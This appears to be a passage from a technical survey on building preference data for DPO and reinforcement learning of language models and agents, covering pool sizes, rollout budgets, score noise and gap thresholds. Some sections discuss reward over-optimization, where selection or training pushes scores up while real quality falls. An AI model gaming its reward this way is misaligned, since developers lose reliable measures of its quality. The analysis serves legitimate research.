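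The number of sampled actions can understate how long sampling takes, because an environment has to carry out each one. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) reports on training coding agents with reinforcement learning in rounds of about two hours. Sampling took 60 to 105 minutes of each round, and the number of containers (isolated environments in which the agents run code) and CPUs limited its speed. Faster hardware for the language model would have done little to shorten it.

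### More candidates or more rollouts

With a fixed budget for rollouts, developers can score many candidates roughly or a few precisely. In Skufca and ben-Avraham's analysis, true values and scoring errors are normally distributed with standard deviations a and b, respectively, and picking the highest score brings only a/√(a² + b²) of the gain that perfect scoring would bring. By symmetry, the same factor applies to the true gap between the best- and worst-scored candidates.

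Suppose a is 0.2 and the results of single rollouts after the same action have a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging four rollouts halves the error, so b is 0.2 and the factor is 0.71. With five candidates the measured gap averages 0.66, but the true gap averages 0.33. Here are some other ways to divide the same 20 rollouts:

| Candidates | Rollouts for each | Average true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.19 |
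| 4 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.33 |

With five to twenty candidates, the split hardly matters. Scoring only two candidates very precisely is a poor use of the budget because there is so little to choose from. With noisier rollouts, the gaps would shrink for every split. Large pools of badly scored candidates also cause other problems, which the next section covers.

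### When scoring is cheap

Scoring actions without executing them removes the need for rollouts. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a training method for agents that operate a computer through its screen, samples a group of candidate actions at each stored state and executes none of them. A process reward model takes the task, the earlier actions and an annotated screenshot, reasons about whether each candidate would help, and passes or fails it. The ten-step example would then require 50 candidates and 50 gradings, with no further actions. Where rollouts are hard to get, as in conversations that need a real user, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly recommends having a judge model score the conversation so far. This makes the labels noisier, but using several judges can reduce the noise.

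Whole responses to a prompt don't need rollouts either, so a pool of N candidates takes N generations and N scorings. Generation normally takes most of the time, because the model writes a response one token at a time, while a reward model can read the finished text in a single pass. Even in agent training, a scorer that writes out its judgements isn't necessarily the bottleneck. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model annotates agents' failed attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. Generating the agent's actions took about 75% of each training step. A step lasted 512 seconds with an annotator reached over the internet and 506 seconds with a small local one.

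Extra candidates at the same prefix can also share some work. The model has to read a prompt before it can respond, but it can store the result and reuse it for every response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) works out what this implies for dividing a budget between prompts and responses. If every response costs the same and reading is free, the best plan is one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible. If reading a prompt costs c_read and writing a response costs c_write, the best number of responses per prompt is

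K = (c_read/c_write)^(2/3), but at least 1

For estimating a model's average reward, a prompt that takes 8 times as much compute to read as a response takes to write should get 4 responses, and one that takes 27 times as much should get 9. This rule can't set N directly for preference pairs, since it sometimes gives N = 1 and a pair needs two responses. It still supports larger pools for an agent with a long history and short actions, provided that a judge scores the candidates. Scoring with rollouts takes so much compute per candidate that the saving on reading hardly matters.

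A lower cost per candidate justifies a larger pool, but the expected value of the best candidate improves only modestly. In an example from Skufca and ben-Avraham, cutting the cost per sample to a tenth raises the optimal number of samples from 10 to about 70. The expected top value rises from 1.54 to 2.38 standard deviations above the mean.

### Larger pools or more pairs

The same candidates can make a few pairs with wide gaps or many pairs with narrow ones. A budget of 16,384 responses gives 8,192 pairs from pools of two, or 1,024 pairs from pools of sixteen. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study which is better for training a reward model. They don't train policies, the models that produce the actions, and they list the effect on policies as an open question.

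Their analysis starts from how often each response ends up as the best or the worst in its pool. Let F(a) be the share of draws that score no higher than action a, and F⁻(a) the share that score strictly lower. Action a is the best of N when all the draws score no higher than a and at least one of them is a itself. If no two different actions have the same score, this gives

P_best(a) = F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N

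and the same argument from the other end gives

P_worst(a) = (1 − F⁻(a))^N − (1 − F(a))^N

Suppose a model writes one of three search queries: a poor one 20% of the time, a fair one 60% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. With N = 2 candidates, the good query is the best in 36% of pools and the worst in 4%. With N = 5, it is the best in 67% and the worst in 0.03%.

Suppose also that the rejected query comes from a separate pool, so that it doesn't depend on the chosen one. With unlimited data, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula then learns

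r(a) = log[P_best(a)/P_worst(a)] + a constant for the prefix

This is the log of the ratio that Pan and colleagues found in the ideal solution for DPO, so the analysis also has some bearing on policies. The learned reward ranks the queries correctly for every N, but the gaps between them change with N. The fair query is equally likely to be the best or the worst, so its ratio is 1. The good query therefore leads it by log(0.36/0.04), or 2.2, with pools of two, and by 7.65 with pools of five. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the good query would beat the fair one 90% of the time with pools of two and 99.95% of the time with pools of five.

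Pukdee and colleagues prove that these differences, which they call margins, grow roughly in proportion to N. The margin between two responses grows faster when the model often produces responses of intermediate quality. A wide margin is useful because a reward model fitted to limited data gets every reward slightly wrong, and it misranks two responses only if the error is larger than the margin.

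In real best-versus-worst selection, both members of a pair come from the same pool, so the chosen query always has the higher true score. A reward model with unbounded outputs could therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the margins. For reward models with bounded outputs, Pukdee and colleagues show that the result approaches the formula above exponentially fast as N grows.

The disadvantage of a large pool is that the same kind of comparison keeps coming up. For the three queries, best-versus-worst selection gives this mixture of pairs, after dropping the pools in which all the queries are the same:

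| N | Good against poor | Good against fair | Fair against poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 16 | 94% | 3% | 3% |

With pools of sixteen, the reward model gets very little evidence about where the fair query belongs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), an earlier paper by Pukdee and others, introduced the relevant concept, connectivity, along with the role of margins. Connectivity is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's theorems allow connectivity to fall exponentially with N but don't prove that it must. It did fall in their measurements on both artificial and real data.

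They combine the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy, in which the penalty for limited data is proportional to

C(n)/(N² × λ)

where n is the number of pairs, C(n) is a term that shrinks as n grows, and λ is the connectivity. A larger N reduces the penalty through the wider margins and increases it through λ. With enough pairs, the penalty is small for any N, so there is little left for a larger pool to improve. The bound doesn't show that small pools should ever overtake large ones, because N² × λ is the same for every n. That claim depends on the experiments.

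### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 16 artificial items and a small neural network as the true scorer. The rejected item was an independent draw. With few training pairs, larger pools gave more accurate reward models. With 8,192 or more pairs, pools of two matched or beat larger pools, and at 131,072 pairs their reward models were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those from pools of eight. The pattern was the same when the rejected item was the worst of a separate pool.

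The setting is very small, though. Each of the 16 items also served as a prompt, so there were only 1,920 different comparisons to learn. The 131,072 pairs could cover each of them 68 times on average, which is more coverage than anyone has for real responses.

The second experiment was more realistic. Pukdee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores and trained a new reward model to reproduce its rankings. Larger pools again helped when there were few pairs. The new model was as accurate with 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 as with 8,192 pairs from pools of two. However, the pools of two reached that accuracy with half as many generated responses (16,384 rather than 32,768).

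This time the small pools eventually matched the larger ones but never did better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses. Pairing the best candidate with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend large pools when preference labels are scarce and small pools when labels are cheap. Whether this advice holds depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise comparisons, not the 4 given by their log₂N estimate, which counts only the rounds. For 2,048 pools, that makes 30,720 comparisons just to find the chosen responses, against 8,192 for the whole dataset with pools of two. If people are comparing long texts two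 at a time, large pools cost more. The advice makes more sense when an annotator can spot the best item at a glance, as Pukdee and colleagues suggest for images, or when prompts are hard to get.

For an agent scored by rollouts, the same arithmetic favours small pools. With m = 4, the 2,048 large pools would need 131,072 rollouts and the 8,192 small ones would need 65,536. The small pools require four times as many prefixes, but an agent passes through a new prefix at every step, and reaching one takes little compute compared with scoring its candidates. It is unknown whether the accuracies would also match, because the experiment used whole responses and a scorer whose rankings were correct by definition.

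The mix of candidates can matter as well as the number. In a test with 512 pairs and pools of four, Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix before selection. Including more low-scoring candidates helped a reward model meant to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced its accuracy. More high-scoring candidates also hurt results on school mathematics problems. The generator was already strong, so the extra candidates left fewer responses between the wrong answers and the right ones.

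The closest large-scale evidence on policies comes from reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to measure how large the groups should be. The best size rose with the total compute budget and then levelled off, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. On easy problems, larger groups made the model more reliable at what it could already solve. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most 6% of the time, larger groups found rare successes, as 1 − (1 − p)^N would predict.

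So more resources favoured larger groups here, while in Pukdee and colleagues' artificial data they favoured smaller pools. One important difference is that GRPO learns from every response in the group, whereas best-versus-worst selection keeps only two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a GRPO paper called "It Takes Two", in which groups of two matched or beat groups of sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. The guide's explanation is that GRPO works mainly by contrasting better responses with worse ones, much as DPO does, and that a larger group mostly adds redundant pairs. The budget may explain some of the disagreement, since small groups in Cheng and colleagues' runs improved quickly at first but stopped improving sooner.

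## Why more candidates can produce worse pairs

When Xiao and colleagues tested pools of whole responses, larger pools often produced worse models. The arithmetic so far suggests that an oversized pool would only waste compute, because as the pool grows, the best candidate gets better, the worst gets worse, and the gap between them widens.

### Results that fall as the pool grows

The experiments used four models: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the base versions of both, which the researchers first fine-tuned on public conversations. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 responses to every prompt at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers scored the responses with a reward model called ArmoRM, then used DPO to train each model on pairs of its best and worst responses. The main measure was the length-adjusted win rate on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.

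The first few extra candidates helped a lot. Going from pools of two to pools of five raised the win rate of the Llama instruct model from 31.86% to 45.23%, and that of the Mistral instruct model from 21.97% to 30.96%. Beyond five, the gains stopped. These are the results for the Llama instruct model, which scored 23.75% before DPO:

| Candidates per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
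| 60 | 42.98% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

As the pool grew, the Mistral instruct model improved slightly and then declined. The base version of Mistral also got worse, while the base version of Llama fluctuated without improving.

With 805 questions, a win rate near 45% has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the rise at 20 candidates is weak evidence of an improvement. The later fall of nearly 5 points is harder to attribute to chance, especially because other models showed a similar pattern. The fall may not be specific to DPO. With SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, Xiao and colleagues got 44.6% from pools of 400 candidates, whereas SimPO's developers had reported 53.7% from pools of five. Differences between the two implementations could explain part of that gap.

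### Twenty-one ways to pair the same responses

To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They selected seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven positions give 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher score. They trained each of four starting models separately on each pairing, producing 84 models.

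The best pairing in most cases was μ + 2σ as chosen and μ − 2σ as rejected. It gave the Llama instruct model a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than best-versus-worst selection from five candidates. With the same chosen response but μ + σ as rejected, the win rate was only 34.63%. Still, none of the 84 models fell below its starting point.

For the Llama instruct model, they repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 responses per prompt:

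| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | |

These numbers suggest that the trouble comes from the lowest-scored response itself, not from too wide a gap. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about 3 standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest with μ − 2σ therefore gives a gap of about 5σ, and so does pairing μ + 2σ with the lowest. Yet the first pairing gave 49.09% and the second 39.35%.

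The drop is also sudden. With the highest-scored response as chosen, moving the rejected response from the mean score down to μ − 2σ changed the win rate by less than 1 point. Moving it down roughly one more standard deviation, to the lowest score, lowered the win rate by 7 points.

### Drawing the rejected response from a smaller pool

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the chosen response from all N candidates and the rejected one from five picked at random. As N grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as bad. With this method, increasing N from 5 to 200 raised the win rate of all four models, except that the Llama instruct model's dipped slightly between 100 and 200. When they replaced ArmoRM with a different reward model, results improved and then levelled off as N grew.

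At N = 400, the paper reports a win rate of 49.1% for its method and 42.0% for best-versus-worst selection. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, the figures were 37.3% and 34.5%. However, the 49.1% matches, after rounding, the table's result for pairing the highest-scored response with one at μ − 2σ, and the unadjusted win rates also match. The 49.1% may therefore come from that pairing rather than the worst-of-five rule.

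The worst of five also only roughly approximates μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution, it averages 1.16σ below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ. Judging by the table, this hardly matters, because rejected responses anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ work about equally well.

The remedy's gain over a plain pool of five candidates depends on the baseline. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, the gain is nearly 4 points. But SimPO's developers had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five candidates, which would leave a gain of less than 1 point for 80 times as much sampling. For an agent that needs rollouts for every candidate, either gain would be hard to justify given the extra sampling.

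### Does a saturated loss explain the decline?

Xiao and colleagues also tracked the training loss for six of the pairings. Best-versus-worst pairs reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best models, which suggests overfitting. In contrast, the loss barely changed when the highest-scoring response was paired with the one at μ + 2σ, presumably because the model could not distinguish two such similar responses.

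Their appendix offers a mathematical explanation. For large N, the expected highest score is about μ + σ√(2 log N) and the lowest is about μ − σ√(2 log N), so the gap is about

2σ√(2 log N)

They put this gap into the DPO loss, −log σ(gap), where the σ outside the bracket is the logistic function. As N grows, the loss flattens and approaches zero. On this account, extreme pairs provide little learning signal, and training fits quirks of the outliers.

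But the DPO loss depends on the margin h, not on the reward model's scores. Multiplying all of ArmoRM's scores by ten would make the appendix's expression saturate much sooner, but the same responses would form the same pairs and training would be identical. The expression also depends only on the gap, so it can't explain why two pairings with gaps of about 5σ gave results almost 10 points apart.

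A modified version of the argument is more convincing. If the lowest-scored response is very unusual, the model may need only a few updates to separate it from the chosen one. The margin then grows quickly, and the pair's weight, σ(−h), shrinks before the model has learned much about what makes an answer good. Training loss would be low, but the model would be mediocre. Among 400 samples, the lowest-scored could well break off, repeat itself or switch language, and training against it would mostly discourage mistakes the model makes once in several hundred attempts. This is a guess, but it could be checked by reading a few dozen of the rejected responses.

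Other researchers have also tried to prevent this problem. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), a method for generating preference data from written standards, sets a minimum and a maximum for the measured quality gap between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't. One reason for the maximum is that a very large gap may reflect something trivial, such as one answer being in the wrong language. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) changes the loss instead. Its bounded version of DPO is less sensitive to the rejected response, and it outperformed the other methods tested across several datasets and model sizes.

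### A gap made entirely of noise

Score error is a separate cause of bad pairs, and it can affect small pools too. Suppose an agent has five equally good actions available at some step, and it completes the task half the time whichever one it takes. Each action's score is the fraction of its four rollouts that pass.

The number of passes for one action is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probability 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The highest of five such counts is at most k with probability F(k)⁵, where F(k) is the chance that a single count is at most k. Its average is therefore

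4 − [F(0)⁵ + F(1)⁵ + F(2)⁵ + F(3)⁵] = 4 − [0.0625⁵ + 0.3125⁵ + 0.6875⁵ + 0.9375⁵] ≈ 3.12

Dividing by four gives an average top score of 0.78, and by symmetry the lowest score averages 0.22. The apparent gap of 0.56 between them is due entirely to chance.

Discarding ties hardly helps, because all five actions get the same score in fewer than 1% of such pools. In 81% of them the gap is at least 0.5, so even a fairly strict gap threshold would let most of these pairs through. With more candidates the illusion gets stronger:

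| Equally good candidates | Average top score | Average bottom score | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

More rollouts per action reduce the false gap, but slowly. With 16 rollouts for each of the five actions, the gap would still be about 0.29.

Training on a pair like this makes one of two equally good actions more likely for no reason. Over many steps these random changes partly cancel out, but they waste training data and can make the agent needlessly rigid.

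Noise can also hide a real difference. Suppose one click on a page leads to success 75% of the time and every other click 50%. Each distinct click in the pool gets four rollouts, and ties are broken at random. If the pool holds the good click and four ordinary ones, the good click becomes the chosen action 49% of the time. With nineteen ordinary clicks, this falls to 21%, because at least one of them nearly always scores well by chance.

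That example is unfavourable to large pools because every added candidate is worse than the one already there. If the extra candidates are as varied as the first few, noise mostly limits how much they can help. For example, if the actions' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an action that passes all four rollouts has an average true success rate of 5/6, or 0.83. In a very large pool, many actions pass all four and get the same score, so the chosen action averages 0.83 however many candidates the developer adds. With nine rollouts each, the limit would be 10/11, or 0.91.

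Wrong labels did little harm in one mathematics experiment. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions from one 4-billion-parameter model and paired them in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. They used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which started at about 71.1%. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%. But all four combinations improved on the starting model, including incorrect solutions as chosen and correct ones as rejected, and the best and worst results differed by only 1.1 points.

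Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. A long solution can contain good steps even when its answer is wrong. A click or a short query contains much less beyond the decision itself, so a reversed label probably does more harm there.

### When the scorer is consistently wrong

Averaging more rollouts reduces random error in the scores, but it doesn't correct a judge that always overrates long queries. A larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that benefits from this bias. Researchers call the result over-optimization, where scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls.

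Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when this happens in best-of-N sampling. Let u be a response's position in the scorer's ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that position. The average true quality of the selected response is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor N u^(N−1) is the density of the winner's position, and it concentrates near 1 as N grows. With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. A reward model can therefore be accurate over most of its range and still fail in the small region near the top that many winners come from. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere as u rises to 1.

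Whether a larger pool helps depends on the scorer's errors. If they follow a normal distribution and are independent of true quality, larger pools keep helping. With Laplace errors, which include more large mistakes, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are more common still, the very highest scores are almost unrelated to quality, and as the pool grows, the selected response eventually becomes no better than a random one. Even normal errors can make selection worse than chance if they are largest for bad responses, because the top score may then usually go to a bad response that the scorer has greatly overrated.

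On real responses, such failures were uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average response. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate with two candidates and 5.9 points less accurate with 32. Three others picked less accurately than random choice from two candidates on, and with 32 their picks were 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a random response.

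Capping N for the affected combinations, at a limit estimated on separate data, recovered about 9 points on average. Setting the cap requires a sample of responses already labeled correct or incorrect. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the statistic for the top of the ranking did, so a scorer that ranks poorly overall may also be unreliable at the extremes.

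Their analysis covers only the best candidate, but the same reasoning applies to the worst. Its position has density N(1 − u)^(N−1), so the average true gap of a best-versus-worst pair is

∫ Q(u) × N [u^(N−1) − (1 − u)^(N−1)] du

With a large pool, the quality of a pair depends on the scorer's accuracy at both the top and bottom of its ranking, and the scorer can fail at each for different reasons. A judge might recognize excellent answers but give its lowest scores to correct answers in an unfamiliar format.

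Errors in ArmoRM's ranking probably don't explain Xiao and colleagues' results. The top of the ranking seems to have been sound, since the highest-scored response did about as well as the one at μ + 2σ when the rejected response was at μ − 2σ. Even if the lowest-scored responses had really been average, the table suggests that training would have reached about 48%, not 42%. Errors could explain the 42% only if those responses had actually been good, which seems unlikely for so many prompts. This again suggests that the lowest-scored responses were bad in an unusual way.

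Over-optimization can also build up during training, even without large pools. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the model continually generates new responses and a judge labels new pairs. They deliberately included a weak judge. When that judge compared the trained models with their starting versions, the trained models often won more than 90% of the time, but their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could drop by more than 10 points.

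Some of these drops came from individual runs that collapsed. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with randomly selected pairs, the average drop was 12.35 points, with a standard deviation of 14.08. With a stronger reward model, win rates were more modest, mostly between 50% and 60%, and the drops were less severe. Xiao and colleagues saw no such drops on four academic benchmarks, but they trained on one fixed set of pairs and had a good reward model.

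### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

Pan and colleagues conclude that how well DPO works depends largely on the chosen response and much less on the rejected one, which seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion. For each prompt, they took five responses from a mixture of sources, used a reward model to sort them into five levels of quality, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. Each AlpacaEval 2 result is an average over three runs.

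| What varied | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, from second-worst to best (rejected: worst) | 15.2% to 20.9% | 25.8% to 36.5% |
| Rejected, from second-best to worst (chosen: best) | 19.2% to 20.9% | 33.6% to 36.5% |

Improving the chosen response added 6 to 11 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of 2 or 3 points. In a further test, the chosen responses were kept fixed and the rejected ones were swapped to change the average reward gap between the two. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 or 8.7 points.

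Part of their theoretical explanation concerns rejected responses that are ordinary samples from the model in training. Because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one,

Σ π(a|x) × ∇ log π(a|x) = ∇ Σ π(a|x) = 0

so the pushes against such samples cancel on average while β is small and the margin stays near zero. What remains is close to plain imitation of the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. In their experiments, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and simple imitation of the same chosen responses reached 35.8%.

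With best-versus-worst selection, though, the pushes against rejected responses add up instead of cancelling, because those responses always come from the bottom of the ranking.

The two sets of results agree more than their summaries suggest. The choice of rejected response seems to matter little unless the response is very strange. In Xiao and colleagues' table, when the chosen response has the highest score, any rejected response between μ − 2σ and μ gives nearly the same win rate, as Pan and colleagues would expect. The results disagree only about the extreme bottom of a large pool, which Pan and colleagues never tested. They rejected the worst of five responses, the pool size Xiao and colleagues recommend for choosing the rejected response, and their best-versus-worst pairs had the highest win rate in both datasets.

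### Bad responses from weaker models

One large experiment appears to contradict even this. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected one response per prompt from each of 30 open models and had a judge model find the best and the worst. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 28.9 points, compared with 7.7 for random pairs. The average gain over four benchmarks was 11.1 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. The one clear loss was a 1.6-point drop on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Random pairs raised the IFEval score by 2.8 points.

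So the worst of 30 was a good rejected response here, probably because the candidates came from different models. The worst of 30 responses from 30 models is often a typical response from a weak model, whereas the worst of 400 from a single model is a rare failure. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a rule that requires no scoring and always prefers the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. This rule raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 31.6 points, slightly more than searching the whole pool did. But for training a reward model, the same pairs did worse than random ones.

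Cai and colleagues, who found that smaller models supply better rejected answers, ran several experiments to find out why. In the first, they trained a 14-billion-parameter student to write code, using a mix of rejected answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the original version of the student. As the Llama model's share rose from 0% to 100%, the student's score rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. The Llama model's answers also take far less compute to generate.

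They then replaced the rejected answers with gibberish of the same length. For the three larger students, this gave about the same result as further training to imitate the chosen answers, so those students learned almost nothing from the gibberish. Wrong answers to a different programming problem worked better than gibberish for students of every size. Some of the benefit remained even after the words and symbols in those answers were shuffled so that the code could no longer run. A useful rejected answer apparently has to resemble an attempt at the task. This fits the idea that the lowest-scored response in a huge pool is too odd for a model to learn much from, although gibberish is more extreme than anything a good model is likely to write.

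In their last experiment, Cai and colleagues had each source model generate eight candidate rejections per prompt, then selected among these by likelihood under the student's reference model. They kept only prompts for which the selected candidates passed exactly the same fraction of unit tests and had nearly the same length. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, favouring unlikely candidates gave 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for favouring likely ones. They attribute the difference to likely wrong answers tending to be near misses, which leave little contrast.

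Two candidates with the same score can therefore differ in value as rejected actions, but it isn't clear how to use this for an agent. In these experiments, all the rejected answers were definitely wrong and the chosen ones came from a stronger teacher. So nobody has shown that rejecting unlikely candidates helps when both actions in a pair come from the same pool. Chen and Yuille's agents improved with the opposite rule, which rejects the most likely wrong action.

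## Keeping only pairs with a large enough score gap

A small scoring error can reverse the labels on a pair with a narrow gap, and Xiao and colleagues got some of their weakest models by training on such pairs. To guard against this, the developer sets a gap threshold and discards every pair whose score gap falls below it.

A gap threshold applies after the whole pool has been drawn and scored, so it doesn't reduce the amount of sampling. It only makes the training set smaller and possibly cleaner. A different rule, which requires a single candidate to reach a minimum score, can end sampling early.

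### How RS-DPO filters pairs

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, applied a threshold to every possible pair in a pool, not just to the best and worst candidates. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 9,000 conversations and then took each prompt through five steps:

1. Sample 16 responses from the fine-tuned model.
2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Form all 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs.
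4. For each pair, compute σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/τ), where r⁺ is the higher score and r⁻ the lower.
5. Keep the pair if the result exceeds a threshold η.

DPO then trains the model on all the pairs that remain. The temperature τ rescales the gaps and is separate from the sampling temperature. At τ = 1, step 4 gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scored response wins, so a threshold of 0.85 keeps the pairs for which the reward model puts that probability above 85%. Solving for the gap gives

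r⁺ − r⁻ > τ × log[η/(1 − η)]

With τ = 1, thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 correspond to minimum score gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. Khaki and colleagues used 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness conversations, which gave 1,236,000 possible pairs. The three thresholds kept 5.2%, 2.6% and 1.0% of them.

### Thresholds compared with best-versus-worst selection

The same study trained models on other kinds of pairs from the same prompts. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 80 two-part questions from MT-Bench on a scale of 1 to 10. It also compared each of their answers to 300 AlpacaEval questions with one from an older OpenAI model.

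| Training pairs | Number of pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 5.12 | 60.2% (2.8) |
| Human-labeled | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% (2.8) |
| Best versus random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% (2.6) |
| Best versus worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% (2.6) |
| Gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% (2.5) |
| Gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% (2.5) |
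| Gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% (2.3) |

Khaki and colleagues conclude that their method consistently beats the alternatives, but the standard errors leave most of that in doubt. If we treat two evaluations as independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The two stricter thresholds lead best-versus-worst selection by only 1.3 and 1.7 points. The loosest leads by 7.2 points, about two standard errors, but it is the best of the three thresholds tried. Best-versus-worst selection leads the human-labeled pairs by a similar margin. It leads best-versus-random pairs by 2.5 points, but best-versus-random pairs did better on a second set of prompts, from the question-answering dataset WebGPT.

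The loosest threshold also did badly on the WebGPT prompts. With the same reward model, it reached 67.6%, compared with 74.9% for the middle threshold, even though it had won by more than 5 points on the other set of prompts.

Two runs in the paper used nearly the same minimum gap, so comparing them gives an idea of the noise. In a separate test, Khaki and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.85 and lowered τ to 0.8, which makes the minimum gap 1.388. A threshold of 0.80 at τ = 1 gives 1.386. The two training sets have 63,796 and 63,938 pairs and should be nearly identical, yet the win rates were 77.3% and 79.7%, and the MT-Bench scores were 5.31 and 5.36.

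A lower threshold also means more training. Every run made four passes over its pairs, so the largest set led to about six times as many updates as the best-versus-worst set. To control for this, Khaki and colleagues cut the set from the strictest threshold to 10,300 pairs. The model trained on this smaller set scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, against 5.34 for best-versus-worst selection. That difference is smaller than the one between the two near-identical runs, and Khaki and colleagues report no AlpacaEval result for the control.

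The control also leaves out the strictest threshold, where it was most needed because that threshold had produced only 2,495 extra pairs. On WebGPT, an equal-sized set scored 5.35 and best-versus-worst selection scored 5.24, but the two sets of pairs came from different reward models. It's therefore quite possible that a gap threshold has no advantage over best-versus-worst selection when the number of pairs is the same.

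### How high to set the minimum gap

A threshold makes sense if the scorer is more reliable when the gap is wide. *WildReward* (2026) found this pattern in reward models trained on real user conversations. Their accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose steadily with the minimum gap, and reached 87% on the half of the comparisons with a gap above 0.2. However, those pairs came from ready-made tests. A gap of the same size is probably less reliable between the best and worst candidates in a pool, because luck inflates that gap.

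*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives a cleaner test of how the gap affects training, because each of its three training sets has 5,000 pairs. One set had gaps of exactly 1 point, another exactly 2, and the third at least 3. The 1-point set was the worst on all six measures of instruction following, scoring 0.4 to 2.6 points below the 2-point set. Gaps of 3 or more improved little on the 2-point set, with changes between −0.4 and +1.5 points.

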